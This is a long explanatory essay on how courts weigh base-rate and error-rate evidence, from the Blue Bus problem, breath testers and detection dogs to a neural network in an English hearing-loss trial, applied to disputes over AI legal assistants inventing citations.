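Defenders of the received view dispute that all these cases involve naked statistics. The psychologist Gary Wells defined the term in 1992 as probabilities that the disputed event did not create. The share of blue buses fits this definition because it would have been the same without an accident, but DNA evidence does not, because the attacker left the DNA. David Enoch and Talia Fisher wrote in 2015 that, DNA aside, the use of statistics to convict people is "extremely uncommon and very controversial". Allen and Smiciklas reply that a DNA match means little until someone estimates how many other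 people would match, which is a base rate. They add that courts rely in the same way on fingerprints, ballistics and handwriting, and that the mail fraud cases involve no physical trace.

*Turner* is the strongest of these examples because it applies a rate for a whole class to one member, as the Blue Bus example does. The mail fraud cases are weaker support, since a company's own routine is much closer to specific evidence than a market share is. In none of the four cases did a figure like 80 percent alone identify the defendant. Together they show that courts have no flat ban on bare statistics, but they do not show that Tribe's plaintiff would win.

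Allen and Smiciklas themselves caution that a reliable statistic is not always sufficient. In a 2010 murder case they describe, investigators found a drop of the victim's blood on the defendant's shoe. The DNA was strong evidence that the blood was hers but weak evidence that he had killed her, because he had lived with her for a long time and nobody knew when the blood had got there. The court therefore held that the evidence could not support a conviction.

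Part of the dispute is over whether the idea of "entirely" statistical evidence makes sense. According to Callen's *Cognitive Science and the Sufficiency of "Sufficiency of the Evidence" Tests*, the legal scholar Daniel Shaviro held that a general rule does bar verdicts based on such evidence, though for bad reasons, while Callen and Allen thought the idea made no sense. Even in the Blue Bus example, the jury hears from the victim that a blue bus was involved. Some philosophers reply that the invented cases are useful because they isolate one feature of the evidence. They have proposed several accounts of that feature, including the evidence's effect on people's incentives to obey the law.

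### When judges treat base rates as relevant

*When Do Courts Think Base Rate Statistics Are Relevant?* (Koehler, 2001) identifies four conditions under which courts tend to regard a base rate as relevant, based on appellate and supreme court opinions and research on how people reason about probability. Each condition can be applied to the case of a lawyer's brief with invented citations.

Courts are more willing to use a base rate when the case appears to have a statistical structure. Whether a particular court decision exists does not look like a statistical question. But if a law firm sues the maker of an AI legal assistant for advertising a false error rate, the rate itself is in dispute, and the natural proof is a count of errors over many answers. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of employment discrimination in 1977, when it accepted statistics as competent proof and warned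 that the other side could rebut them.

A base rate is also useful against a claim that something happened by chance. Suppose three of the 30 citations in a brief are invented, and the maker says that its tool invents one in 1,000 and the firm was unlucky. If the errors are independent, the probability of three or more is about 4 in a million. At the 6.57 percent rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, it is about 32 percent. An outside measurement of the tool near the higher rate would count heavily against the maker's explanation. Assuming independence makes that explanation look less likely than it is, though, because one bad prompt can produce several false citations at once.

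Courts are more receptive to a base rate when its reference class incorporates specific features of the case. Howe had CoCounsel draft an appeal brief from the trial court's documents. Tests of the same version on the same job would be much better evidence about his brief than the 17 to 33 percent range, which covers research questions put to several products. The results from *NitiBench+* show that a rate measured without a search tool could be badly wrong for a system that had one.

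The remaining condition is that more specific evidence is difficult or impossible to get. Most invented citations don't meet it, because anyone can look them up. It would be met if Howe had denied that the AI produced the false quotations and nobody had kept CoCounsel's draft. Suppose 1 percent of briefs contain a false quotation when lawyers work alone and 5 percent do when they edit an AI draft. If the lawyers make as many of their own mistakes either way, the AI accounts for (5 − 1)/5, or 80 percent, of the AI-assisted briefs with false quotations. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied the same arithmetic to birth defects and the drug Bendectin. It required studies showing that the drug more than doubled the risk, because otherwise the drug would not be the more likely cause of a particular child's injury.

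Koehler's conditions describe how judges tend to behave, and some are better reasons than others. A closer reference class makes a rate more informative, but the look of a case doesn't. A judge who calls an error rate irrelevant to a single citation probably means it is insufficient, since the threshold for relevance is so low. Enoch and Fisher cite Koehler's article to support the view that courts prefer individualized evidence. Allen and Smiciklas think it supports their own view instead, because the conditions roughly match their criteria of reliability and helpfulness.

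### What courts lose by ignoring base rates

Koehler and Shaviro (1990) argue in *Veridical Verdicts* that a base rate is as good as any other evidence of equal strength for reaching accurate verdicts, meaning those the law would require if all the facts were known. All evidence carries some risk of error, and a base rate only makes that risk explicit. If several witnesses make it 80 percent probable that a defendant is guilty, a conviction has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, just as it would if the 80 percent came from a statistic.

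A problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates how ignoring base rates leads to error. A taxi causes an accident at night and drives off. Of the city's taxis, 85 percent are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness who identifies taxi colours correctly 80 percent of the time at night says the taxi was blue. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 of the 15 blue taxis and mistake 17 of the 85 green ones for blue. The probability that the taxi was blue is therefore 12/29, or about 41 percent. A court that always believed the witness would be wrong in 17 of every 29 cases in which the witness said blue.

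Cohen objected that the colours of a city's taxis are a weak guide to which ones have accidents. Koehler and Shaviro agree that a rate for accidents at night would be better. But a court that ignores the citywide rate is in effect assuming that blue and green are equally likely, which is a worse guess than the citywide rate. They do accept that if the party offering the rate could easily have obtained a more specific one, the court may infer that the specific rate would have been unfavourable to that party.

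How much accuracy a court gains by relying on a statistic depends on the rate. In 100 lawsuits like the Blue Bus case, always holding the company liable would produce 80 correct verdicts instead of 20. In the rodeo's 1,000 lawsuits, always finding for the organizers would produce 501 instead of 499. Neither policy is as accurate as finding out what happened, and plaintiffs who can win with a statistic have less reason to investigate. In a 2003 passage that Allen and Smiciklas quote, a federal appeals court similarly said that plaintiffs should make a sufficient search before they use up a court's time.

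Koehler and Shaviro do not claim that courts should adopt their approach overall, since trials have aims besides accuracy. They also warn that using a rate as evidence can change it. If prosecutors could tell juries what share of past defendants had been guilty, they might charge people on weaker evidence, and the share would fall. Likewise, a company that knew courts would accept a benchmark score would have more reason to tune its AI system to the benchmark.

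### Actual persuasion

Niall's address gives a judge's reasons for resisting bare statistics that go beyond bad arithmetic. Where the arithmetic is the problem, he says, "the answer lies in better maths". One of his examples is a robbery trial in Victoria in which a telephone company's witness put the probability that the accused's phone had been in a mapped zone at 95 percent. The appeal court held that the jury should not have heard the figure, because the prosecution had not shown that the witness had the expertise to give it and the witness had given different accounts of where it came from. An error rate for an AI system should also be excluded if nobody can explain how the testers arrived at it.

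Niall's deeper objection would apply even to a perfect statistic. Australian civil courts ask whether the judge feels "an actual persuasion" that the event occurred, which is close to the actual belief required in *Smith*. Niall says a judgment based on population data might be defensible, but it "would lack the normative force that the rule of law requires". Koehler and Shaviro would call this a policy concern separate from accuracy, and Krauss doubts that people affected by a trial would accept less accuracy to address it.

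Niall's main civil example is the case of Peterson, who had a heart attack in 2003 while taking the painkiller Vioxx. The trial judge found that the drug had materially increased the risk, but an appeal court ruled against Peterson because he had other risk factors that could readily explain the heart attack. The court said that evidence about the usual case had no value unless his was the usual case.

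That is too strong as a statement about probability. Suppose a drug raises an average person's risk of a heart attack from 1 percent to 2 percent, so it accounts for half of the heart attacks among average users. Among users whose risk was already 5 percent, it accounts for only one in six heart attacks if it adds one percentage point to everyone's risk, but still half if it doubles everyone's risk. Personal details can therefore make a general figure much weaker evidence about an individual without making it worthless.

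Australian courts use probabilities more readily when they assess what would have happened or what will happen. Niall explains that they adjust damages for the chance of a future event unless that chance is below about 1 percent or above about 99 percent. A firm that had bought a faulty AI legal assistant could therefore use the assistant's error rate quite directly to claim the future cost of checking its work. The same rate would be much weaker proof that last month's brief contained a false citation.

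### An error rate offered against one AI system

An error rate for similar systems is nearly always relevant to a dispute about one of them, but it is seldom enough to decide the dispute. Often this is because the rate is too low to show that an error was likely, not because courts distrust statistics. The range for legal research tools is 17 to 33 percent, so a court that trusted it completely would still have to find that a given answer was probably not hallucinated.

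*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that the newer of two Haiku models invented 56.8 percent of its academic references. Suppose someone claims that a reference from this model is invented and offers only that figure as evidence. The probability is higher than in the rodeo example, but under *Smith* the claim would presumably still fail for lack of actual belief. Allen and Smiciklas would ask whether the tests were reliable and resembled the model's use in this case. The claimant could also have searched a library catalogue in a few minutes. Offering only the rate invites the suspicion that Koehler and Shaviro describe, that the claimant did search and found the reference.

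A rate is more likely to decide a case when no such check is possible, as with a deleted draft, and when some specific evidence points the same way. It then matters who could have kept the draft. If the maker of the tool had the logs but offers only a low average error rate, the maker comes under suspicion.

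## How do courts treat general performance figures for machines, tests and detection dogs?

For decades courts have relied on breath testers, laboratory tests and police dogs, all of which sometimes err. Judges who hear disputes about the results have come to ask separately whether this kind of instrument works, whether this particular one works, and whether it worked properly on this occasion. An average error rate for a type of device is good evidence about the type, weaker evidence about one device, and weaker still about one result.

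### Breath testers

Daniel Ilg crashed his car in Cincinnati on 22 October 2011. At the police station, he blew into an Intoxilyzer 8000, which measured 0.143 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath, above Ohio's limit of 0.08.

Ilg could not argue that Intoxilyzer 8000s are unreliable in general. Ohio's legislature had left it to the state's director of health to approve breath-testing methods, and the director had approved this model. In *State v. Vega* (1984), the state's supreme court had barred drivers from using expert testimony to attack the general reliability of approved tests. The court was deciding who should judge the machines, not holding that approved machines never err. It explained in a later case that the director has scientific expertise that judges lack.

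In *Cincinnati v. Ilg* (2014), a driver named Ilg asked for more than three years of records from the machine that had tested his breath. The health department stores data from every test that each machine performs, but the official in charge testified that producing a copy without other drivers' personal details would take an extra employee and about $100,000. When the department missed the court's deadline, the trial judge excluded Ilg's breath test. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld that decision because approval of a machine model does not stop a driver from arguing that one machine malfunctioned or that one result was wrong.

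The city had objected that Ilg had not shown how other drivers' tests affected the validity of his own. Those tests could be evidence about the validity of his test without affecting it, just as a subpostmaster's complaint could be evidence of a bug that it did not cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ohio has 100 approved machines. Ninety-nine of them read falsely high in 0.1 percent of tests, and a faulty one does so in 20 percent. The average is 0.3 percent, which might well satisfy a health director, but nobody could tell from it that one machine misreads one driver in five.

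Ilg also maintained that his machine had tested only 53 people, and more than 10 percent of them twice because of errors. The repeat tests are limited evidence of unreliability, because detecting an error is different from reporting a false reading as true. Frequent retests may mean that the machine is failing or that its safeguards are working well. Ilg's expert testified that he needed the records to evaluate the test, and no one from the health department testified that the records were irrelevant.

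Those records were also an aggregate statistic, but for a much narrower class. A bad history would make a false reading more likely without showing that the machine misread Ilg that night. Another Ohio case, *Columbus v. Taylor* (1988), dealt more directly with a single reading. The trial court excluded an expert's report on simulated tests of the accused, which had been run on a different machine. But it let the expert tell the jury that burping can contaminate a breath sample, which could matter a great deal if the accused had burped.

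Courts might adopt a rule like *Vega* for AI, refusing to hear claims that a model version is unreliable once a regulator has approved it. Challenges to an individual system would work differently, though, because breath testers of the same model wear and drift apart, whereas copies of an AI model with the same settings are identical. Users differ in how they deploy the model, so someone in Ilg's position would want the settings of the system that produced the output, as well as its past results.

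### Detection dogs

In June 2006 William Wheetley, a police officer in Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Wheetley's dog Aldo sniffed the outside of the truck and signalled drugs at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs that Aldo was trained to detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo signalled at the same handle, and this time the search turned up nothing of interest.

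American police may search a vehicle if they have probable cause, which requires a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Florida's supreme court ruled that Aldo's signal, called an alert, had not given police probable cause. The court said the state must always produce a set of records that includes the dog's performance in the field, including the number of alerts after which officers found nothing. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

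In *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Florida Supreme Court. In her opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan objected to any fixed checklist and remarked that a rookie dog could never pass the Florida court's. She also argued that field records can make a dog look better or worse than it is. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the officer doesn't search it, so the miss goes unrecorded. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs were well hidden or had left a smell behind. Harris admitted that he regularly cooked methamphetamine, and Wheetley thought Harris had carried the odour to the door handle on his hands.

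In a controlled test, by contrast, the testers know which cars contain drugs. The Court therefore held that good results in a recent training or certification programme can be enough reason to trust an alert, unless the defendant rebuts them. It added that police forces have their own reasons to want accurate dogs, since false alerts waste time and put officers at needless risk.

The same choice arises for AI between benchmarks and deployment records. Unlike a benchmark, an incident list has no answer key, so it can miss real failures and include events that were not failures, as a dog's field log can.

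The Court's argument supports controlled testing as a measure of how well the dog detects drugs, but the legal question was how likely the truck was to contain evidence. Even an accurate dog can give mostly false alerts if few of the cars it sniffs contain drugs. Suppose a dog alerts to 95 percent of cars that contain drugs and 5 percent of cars that don't, a likelihood ratio of 19. In a training yard where half the cars contain drugs, 95 percent of its alerts are correct. On a road where 2 percent of the cars do, 1,000 sniffs would produce 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so only 28 percent would be correct.

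Training results can't reveal what share of a dog's alerts are correct in the field, because the trainers decide how many cars to put drugs in. Field records can, although lingering smells would make the share look too low. The Court asserted that a well-trained dog's alert normally makes it fairly probable that officers will find drugs or evidence of a drug crime, and one would test that claim with field records. Other facts may raise the probability in a particular stop, such as Harris's shaking and rapid breathing when Wheetley approached.

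For the same reason, if a program flags invented citations, its flags would be correct far more often for a model that invents many citations than for one that invents few. The program's developer could truthfully report the same test results to users of both models.

Controlled tests also vary in quality. In the Supreme Court, Harris questioned whether Aldo's training had used enough blind tests, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are and so cannot give the dog a hint. He had not raised this at trial, so the Court declined to consider it. An AI evaluation similarly loses its value if the questions have leaked into the training data. Aldo's logs recorded that he always found the hidden drugs and performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two possible grades. A buyer of an AI system would want more information from its maker, starting with the rate of false alarms.

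The Court left defendants free to show that even a reliable dog's alert was wrong in their case, for example because the officer had cued the dog, knowingly or not, or because the two were working in unfamiliar conditions. But it would not count the failed search against the alert, because probable cause depends on what the officer knew before the search. Most disputes about an AI output are about whether the output was correct, and a false citation is still false however well the tool did in tests.

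### Framework and diagnostic evidence

Faigman and colleagues' distinction between framework and diagnostic evidence fits these cases. They imagine a woman of thirty-eight with breast cancer who sues her doctor for not recommending a mammogram. The doctor's expert offers framework evidence, which is about women in general, testifying that, according to research, the best age for the test is between forty and fifty. The woman's expert offers diagnostic evidence, which is about her. This expert knows the research but has seen hundreds of patients, some with histories like hers, and believes she should have been told to have the test at thirty-five.

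The two kinds of testimony can go wrong in different ways, and Faigman and colleagues argue that courts should apply different standards to them. One can check the general claim by asking how large the studies were and whether others have repeated them. The woman's expert relies on an ability to recognize which patients are exceptions, and good studies of mammograms do not show that this expert has that ability. Courts sometimes limit experts to the general findings and sometimes let them apply those findings to the person in the case, and judges rarely explain which they have chosen or why.

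In a dispute about a brief like Howe's, a researcher who had measured hallucination rates for legal tools would be a framework expert, and an engineer who had examined the tool's logs for that draft would be a diagnostic expert. The researcher might not know how to read the logs. Tests of one machine or deployment fall between the two, since they apply the general findings to a particular system but still provide only general evidence about its next output.

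| Question | Breath tester | Detection dog | AI legal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this kind work? | The health director's approval of the Intoxilyzer 8000 | Research on whether trained dogs can detect drugs | Benchmark scores for the model version |
| Does this one work? | The records of machine 80-004052 | Aldo's certification and training logs | Tests with the firm's own instructions and tools |
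| Did it work this time? | Whether the driver's sample was contaminated | Whether the handler cued the dog | The saved draft, compared with the sources it cites |

Federal law on expert testimony covers both a method's general reliability and its use in the particular case. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* summarizes Rule 702 as requiring the party offering an expert opinion to show that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that reliable principles and methods produced it, and that it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. An opinion based on a method with a very low error rate can still fail the last condition, for instance because a technician mixed up two samples.

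### The proposed federal rule on AI output

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly cover a witness with no expertise who reports what the system produced. Judge Furman's committee gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

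The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version would have applied Rule 702's conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. It exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

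The draft drew more than 70 written comments. The American Association for Justice thought it was so broad that it might cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Other critics expected the cost of technical experts to favour rich litigants. A few thought a rule was premature. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

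Commenters also disagreed about whether a good error rate can take the place of an expert. Some wanted courts always to require an expert, while others thought unbiased validation tests could show that an AI system is reliable. The committee's May 2026 redraft, which Furman sets out in full, takes a middle position. It covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert, but a judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The accompanying note gives as examples convincing validation tests and objective studies that find a low error rate.

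General performance figures could therefore carry more of the burden than they do in Ohio's drink-driving cases, where a driver can always go on to dispute the particular result. The note limits this by asking judges to look at how well the figures fit the case. They should consider, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether someone has validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand"
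- which records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it

These conditions exclude many impressive scores. Suppose a face recognition program errs once in 1,000 comparisons of passport photographs, and the police give it a dark, blurred frame from a petrol station camera. The passport figure would show that the program can recognize faces, but the judge and jury would learn little from it about the match in this case.

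If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises judges to find its reliability unproven in most cases. The party offering the output may overcome this with an expert who explains how the developers trained the system and points to validation studies with a low error rate. This seems right in principle. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. But the approach is only as good as the studies, and when a system is opaque, it is harder to notice that a study measured the wrong thing.

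In June 2026 the Standing Committee, which oversees the rules committees, sent the redraft back for further study. Panelists discussed the redraft's scope at the October conference in Boston that Baker Botts described. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI and evidence.

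In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, LCJ, a group of lawyers that takes part in federal rulemaking, also questions whether the other side can meaningfully test admitted machine output at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. The committee's note concedes the problem and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

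Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to AI output. The rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, but it has many exceptions. The committee had thought the rule a poor fit because its remedy is to put the speaker on the stand, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin replies that the exceptions are well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad. Many of them depend on how a statement came about, such as whether a business made it as a routine record, so his approach would probably shift courts' attention from average error rates to how the output was produced.

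Ontario is considering a rule that would make parties disclose the AI system behind their evidence, its training methods and the prompts they used, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The prompts are particularly useful because they concern the output in dispute rather than the system in general. The Toronto Lawyers' Association thought existing rules could already handle such cases.

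### A neural network in a hearing-loss trial

The English High Court case *David Abbott & Ors v Ministry of Defence* (2026) shows how far a good validation score can be from the answer a court needs. More than 10,000 former members of the armed forces have claimed compensation for hearing damage from military noise. The Ministry conceded that all the claimants in the main group had been exposed to enough noise to cause such damage. But people also lose their hearing through age or for no known reason, and no test can tell with certainty which cause is responsible. The court compared four methods of diagnosis.

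Three of them apply written rules to a person's hearing test, such as looking for a dip at certain pitches. The fourth, MLP(18), is a neural network that takes a man's age and the hearing test results for both ears. Brian Moore, one of the claimants' experts, developed it with Josef Schlittenlacher. They trained it to distinguish men who were claiming for military hearing loss from German men with no known exposure to intense sound.

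On data kept back for evaluation, MLP(18) identified 98.6% of affected people (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.2% of unaffected people (its specificity). It performed better overall than the rule-based methods. The best of those, Moore's revised rule for military cases, had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 63% when a positive result in either ear was enough.

Mark Lutman, whose figures the Ministry relied on, applied MLP(18) to people from two older surveys who had no record of heavy noise exposure. The published specificity implies that the network should wrongly diagnose about 10 percent of them. In the British survey it diagnosed 52.6 percent. Among men in that group with at least a modest hearing loss, it diagnosed 92.6 percent.

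According to Lutman, the network had learned to tell claimants from non-claimants, which is a different task from telling noise damage from other hearing loss. Nearly everyone who sues has lost some hearing, so a network that mostly responds to hearing loss will look excellent when tested against a control group with good hearing but will be almost useless in court.

The table shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. It assumes that half of the claimants really have noise damage and the network identifies 98.6 percent of them. The false positive rates in the lower three rows come from the British survey.

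| Comparison group | Wrongly diagnosed | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Probability of noise damage after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's German controls | 9.8% | 10.1 | 91% |
| Men up to 50 | 37.7% | 2.6 | 72% |
| Everyone without noise exposure | 52.6% | 1.9 | 65% |
| Men with some hearing loss | 92.6% | 1.06 | 52% |

In the bottom row, a positive result raises the probability from 50 to 52 percent, so the network contributes next to nothing.

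Lutman's figures had weaknesses too. The British survey dates from 1979 to 1986, and Moore argued that the nation's hearing had since improved and that some participants had probably been exposed to damaging noise. Lutman answered that stricter screening gave nearly the same results. The epidemiology experts agreed that the ideal comparison group would be people who had passed the forces' medical screening and then served without exposure to military noise, but no published study claims to have found such a group. The sensitivity figure was also uncertain, because Moore had to assume that the claimants in his database really had noise damage. Lutman pointed out that, on this assumption, a test that always gave a positive result would have a perfect sensitivity of 1.0.

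The judge, Garnham, wrote that he could reject MLP(18) "in short order". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI Use* (2026) says that the court gave no weight to evidence from an AI-based tool because nobody could understand how it reached its results or examine its workings. It adds that the court did not analyse the point in detail. It does not name the tool, but MLP(18) was the only one of the four methods built with machine learning.

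The court therefore gave no weight to the method with the best published score and preferred Moore's revised rule, which an expert can check by hand against a hearing test. The network's opacity made the dispute over accuracy harder to resolve, so the objection that opacity alone is a poor reason to reject an accurate instrument has less force here. The parties could see which features of a hearing test produced a diagnosis under the written rules and argue about whether noise causes them, but for the network they could only compare totals from groups that both sides thought imperfect.

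The judge, Garnham, treated the figures for all the methods cautiously. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Causation and quantum in MOD hearing loss claims*, reports that he regarded sensitivity and specificity as rough estimates that deserve little weight. He found the positive predictive value, the probability that someone with a positive result has the condition, more useful. But he held that a value above 0.5 does not by itself prove a claim on the balance of probabilities, the English civil standard, although the epidemiologists had agreed in their joint report that it does.

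The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a predictive value above 0.5 would meet the standard of proof if it took account of everything known about the claimant, but it takes account only of the test result and an assumed share of affected people. Jack Craggs, one of the two men whose claims were tried, had hearing tests in 2017, 2021 and 2024 with features that fitted noise damage in his left ear. But his army tests from 1997 to 2001 were all normal, as were his workplace tests for many years afterwards, and the judge found him evasive about his hearing. He lost that part of his claim. He won compensation for tinnitus (ringing in the ears) because he described its onset consistently, his mother supported his account and the medical experts on both sides attributed it to military noise.

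Both sides accepted that the other man, Christopher Lambie, had noise damage, but they disagreed about his future earnings. English courts often use the Ogden Tables, which include average figures for how disability affects employment. Those figures would have given Lambie more than six times his annual take-home pay. The judge awarded him the equivalent of 12 months' earnings, because he had not been unemployed for a day since he was 18 and his employer valued him highly. Garnham wrote that average figures for a class may be a "useful starting point or cross check", but will not often displace an assessment of the individual.

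In a later English case, *Cornwall Council v M and F* (2026), the judge did not need performance figures to give an expert's evidence little weight. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the expert, a social worker, had used Microsoft Copilot to write an entire report from her notes. Two of her reports still contained Copilot's comments on their wording, including one that a version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. The judge also noticed that the writing did not resemble the way she spoke in court.

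### Testing software on cases like the one in court

The Ministry of Defence also tried MLP(18) on a hypothetical claimant. It entered hearing data for a 60-year-old man whose hearing loss was due to age alone and whose hearing was worse than that of 60 percent of men his age. The network returned 0.565, which counts as a diagnosis of noise damage because it is above 0.5. Moore replied that if such a man had a history of noise exposure, he probably did have noise damage. But on that view, the evidence for noise damage is the history of exposure, and the network adds little to it.

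Abebe and colleagues propose a procedure called robust adversarial testing, which would make this kind of testing systematic. Defence lawyers would define a range of inputs that resemble the evidence in the case, then look for errors that the evidentiary software makes within that range. A general validation study would no longer settle whether the software can handle, for example, a tiny sample from three people, two of them brothers.

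An adversarial search is good at finding weaknesses, but it can exaggerate them. With enough attempts, a determined tester could probably find an input that defeats almost any program, and one failure shows only that failure is possible. Drawing inputs at random from the agreed range and counting the errors is more informative. If a laboratory prepared 100 mixtures like the one in the case and the software wrongly implicated nobody, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its error rate for such mixtures at about 3 percent. If it wrongly implicated ten people, a jury should hear about it, however good the program's overall record.

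The test also requires someone to know the right answers. A laboratory that mixes DNA from volunteers knows whose it is, and a law firm can give an AI assistant questions its lawyers have already researched. MLP(18) can't be tested this way because no one can establish for certain which former soldiers lost their hearing to gunfire.

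## Why might a statistic be worse than specific evidence of equal strength?

Evidence about a particular machine is usually stronger than an average for many machines, which gives courts a reason to prefer it. Philosophers have asked about cases where it is no stronger. Suppose a witness who is right 70 percent of the time says that a blue bus caused an accident. Now suppose that nobody saw the bus's colour, but the Blue Bus Company runs 70 percent of the buses in the area. In both cases, the evidence seems to make it 70 percent probable that the company's bus was responsible, yet most people would hold the company liable only in the first.

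One can construct a similar pair for an AI system. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that 90 percent of the AI legal assistants on the market are sound, meaning that they invent fewer than 1 percent of their citations. A law firm that picks one at random has a 90 percent chance of getting a sound one. A second firm knows nothing about the market and thinks its assistant is as likely to be unsound as sound. It runs a test that 90 percent of sound assistants and 10 percent of unsound ones pass. If the assistant passes, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the probability that it is sound is also 90 percent.

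The philosophical accounts of the difference are about trials, and their authors might not accept extending them to the law firms.

### Causal connection

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that market shares lack a suitable causal connection with an accident. In her example, Red Cab runs six out of ten taxis in town, and a taxi of unknown colour forces a driver into a parked car. Other evidence could supply a causal connection. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had held a party for its drivers that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the accident. If a red taxi with a drunk driver hit another car four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. But the accident doesn't explain Red Cab's share of the taxis, the share doesn't explain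 the accident, and nothing in the evidence explains both.

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A jury that declares a defendant liable imposes a loss and does not merely report a probability.
2. People should make such a declaration only if they have good reason to think that something guarantees its truth, so that they would not be right just by luck.
3. Evidence about an accident can supply this guarantee only through a suitable causal connection.
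4. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection.
5. A verdict against Red Cab on that evidence would therefore be unjust, even if one of its taxis did cause the accident.

A guarantee in Thomson's sense does not require certainty. She thought she could know there was cold chicken in the refrigerator because she had put some there that morning, even though burglars might have eaten it. How sure a speaker has to be depends on how much the listener would lose by relying on a false claim.

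Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, object that the causal requirement fails when the statistic reaches 100 percent. If nobody in a stadium bought a ticket, that is enough to convict any spectator of gatecrashing, although it has no causal link with what that spectator did. Thomson made an explicit exception for such cases, but Enoch and Fisher call it ad hoc. The objection shows that a causal connection is not always necessary, but it may still matter when the figure is 70 or 90 percent.

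On the causal account, a test of an AI system is preferable to a statistic because the assistant's soundness helps to explain why it passed. The share of sound assistants on the market has no such link with the soundness of this one. But Thomson thought that statistics could sometimes have a causal connection. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that pattern and the refusal to hire a particular applicant, so the figures are evidence about that refusal.

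The error rate of a single model version resembles the employer's figures, because the same trained network produces the errors that testers count and, if a disputed citation is invented, that error too. A rate pooled over many companies' models has a weaker causal connection to the disputed error, but it may still have some, because companies may share training methods that reward guessing. The causal account therefore gives a reason to prefer the rate for the same version, regardless of how many data points each rate has.

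Statistics alone may be inadequate evidence even if standards of proof are probabilistic. *Just probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) combines Thomson's analysis with formal methods of causal inference to argue that legal standards of proof are probability thresholds, but that statistics alone are not enough to derive the probabilities. On this view, someone who ignores how an error came about has not yet worked out how probable it is.

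### Sensitivity

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) begin with lotteries in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. Someone who holds one of a million tickets and hasn't heard the result doesn't know that the ticket has lost, although it almost certainly has. But someone whose ticket had better odds, and who then reads different winning numbers in the newspaper, does know that it lost. This seems true even if, because of a possible misprint, the probability that this ticket won is also one in a million.

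They suggest that the difference lies in what would have happened if the ticket had won. The newspaper would probably have printed its numbers, but the odds would have been the same. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Their argument about evidence then needs two premises. The first is that a sensitive belief is better, other things being equal, than an insensitive one. The second is that if a different bus had been involved, the witness would probably have said something different, but the market shares would have been the same. It follows that a finding based on market share is worse in one respect than an equally probable finding based on the witness.

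Bayes' rule also treats the two kinds of evidence differently. The witness's statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The market share has a ratio of 1, because it would be the same whichever company's bus was involved, so it sets the prior odds instead, at 70 to 30. A court with both pieces of evidence should multiply them, which gives odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84 percent. *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, Ross's survey of the debate, describes a theory by Edward Cheng in which proof consists of comparing how well each side's story accounts for the evidence. Bare statistics do badly on that theory because both stories usually fit them equally well.

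The rate for legal assistants is insensitive in the same way. If the first firm's assistant were unsound, about 90 percent of the assistants on the market would still be sound, whereas if the second firm's assistant were unsound, it would probably have failed the test. Both firms start with a 90 percent probability that their assistant is sound, but the market figure gives every assistant that same probability, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them. A more thorough survey would only make the figure more precise. A second, independent pass would raise the odds that the tested assistant is sound to 81 to 1, or about 99 percent.

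Evidence can be sensitive to one claim but not another. A test of a model version is sensitive to whether that version is sound, but not to whether a citation the version supplied last month is real, because the test result would have been the same either way. The causal and sensitivity accounts conflict here. The version's error rate is causally connected to the disputed citation, because the same network produced both, but it is not sensitive to whether the citation is real. Only something like looking up the case satisfies both accounts.

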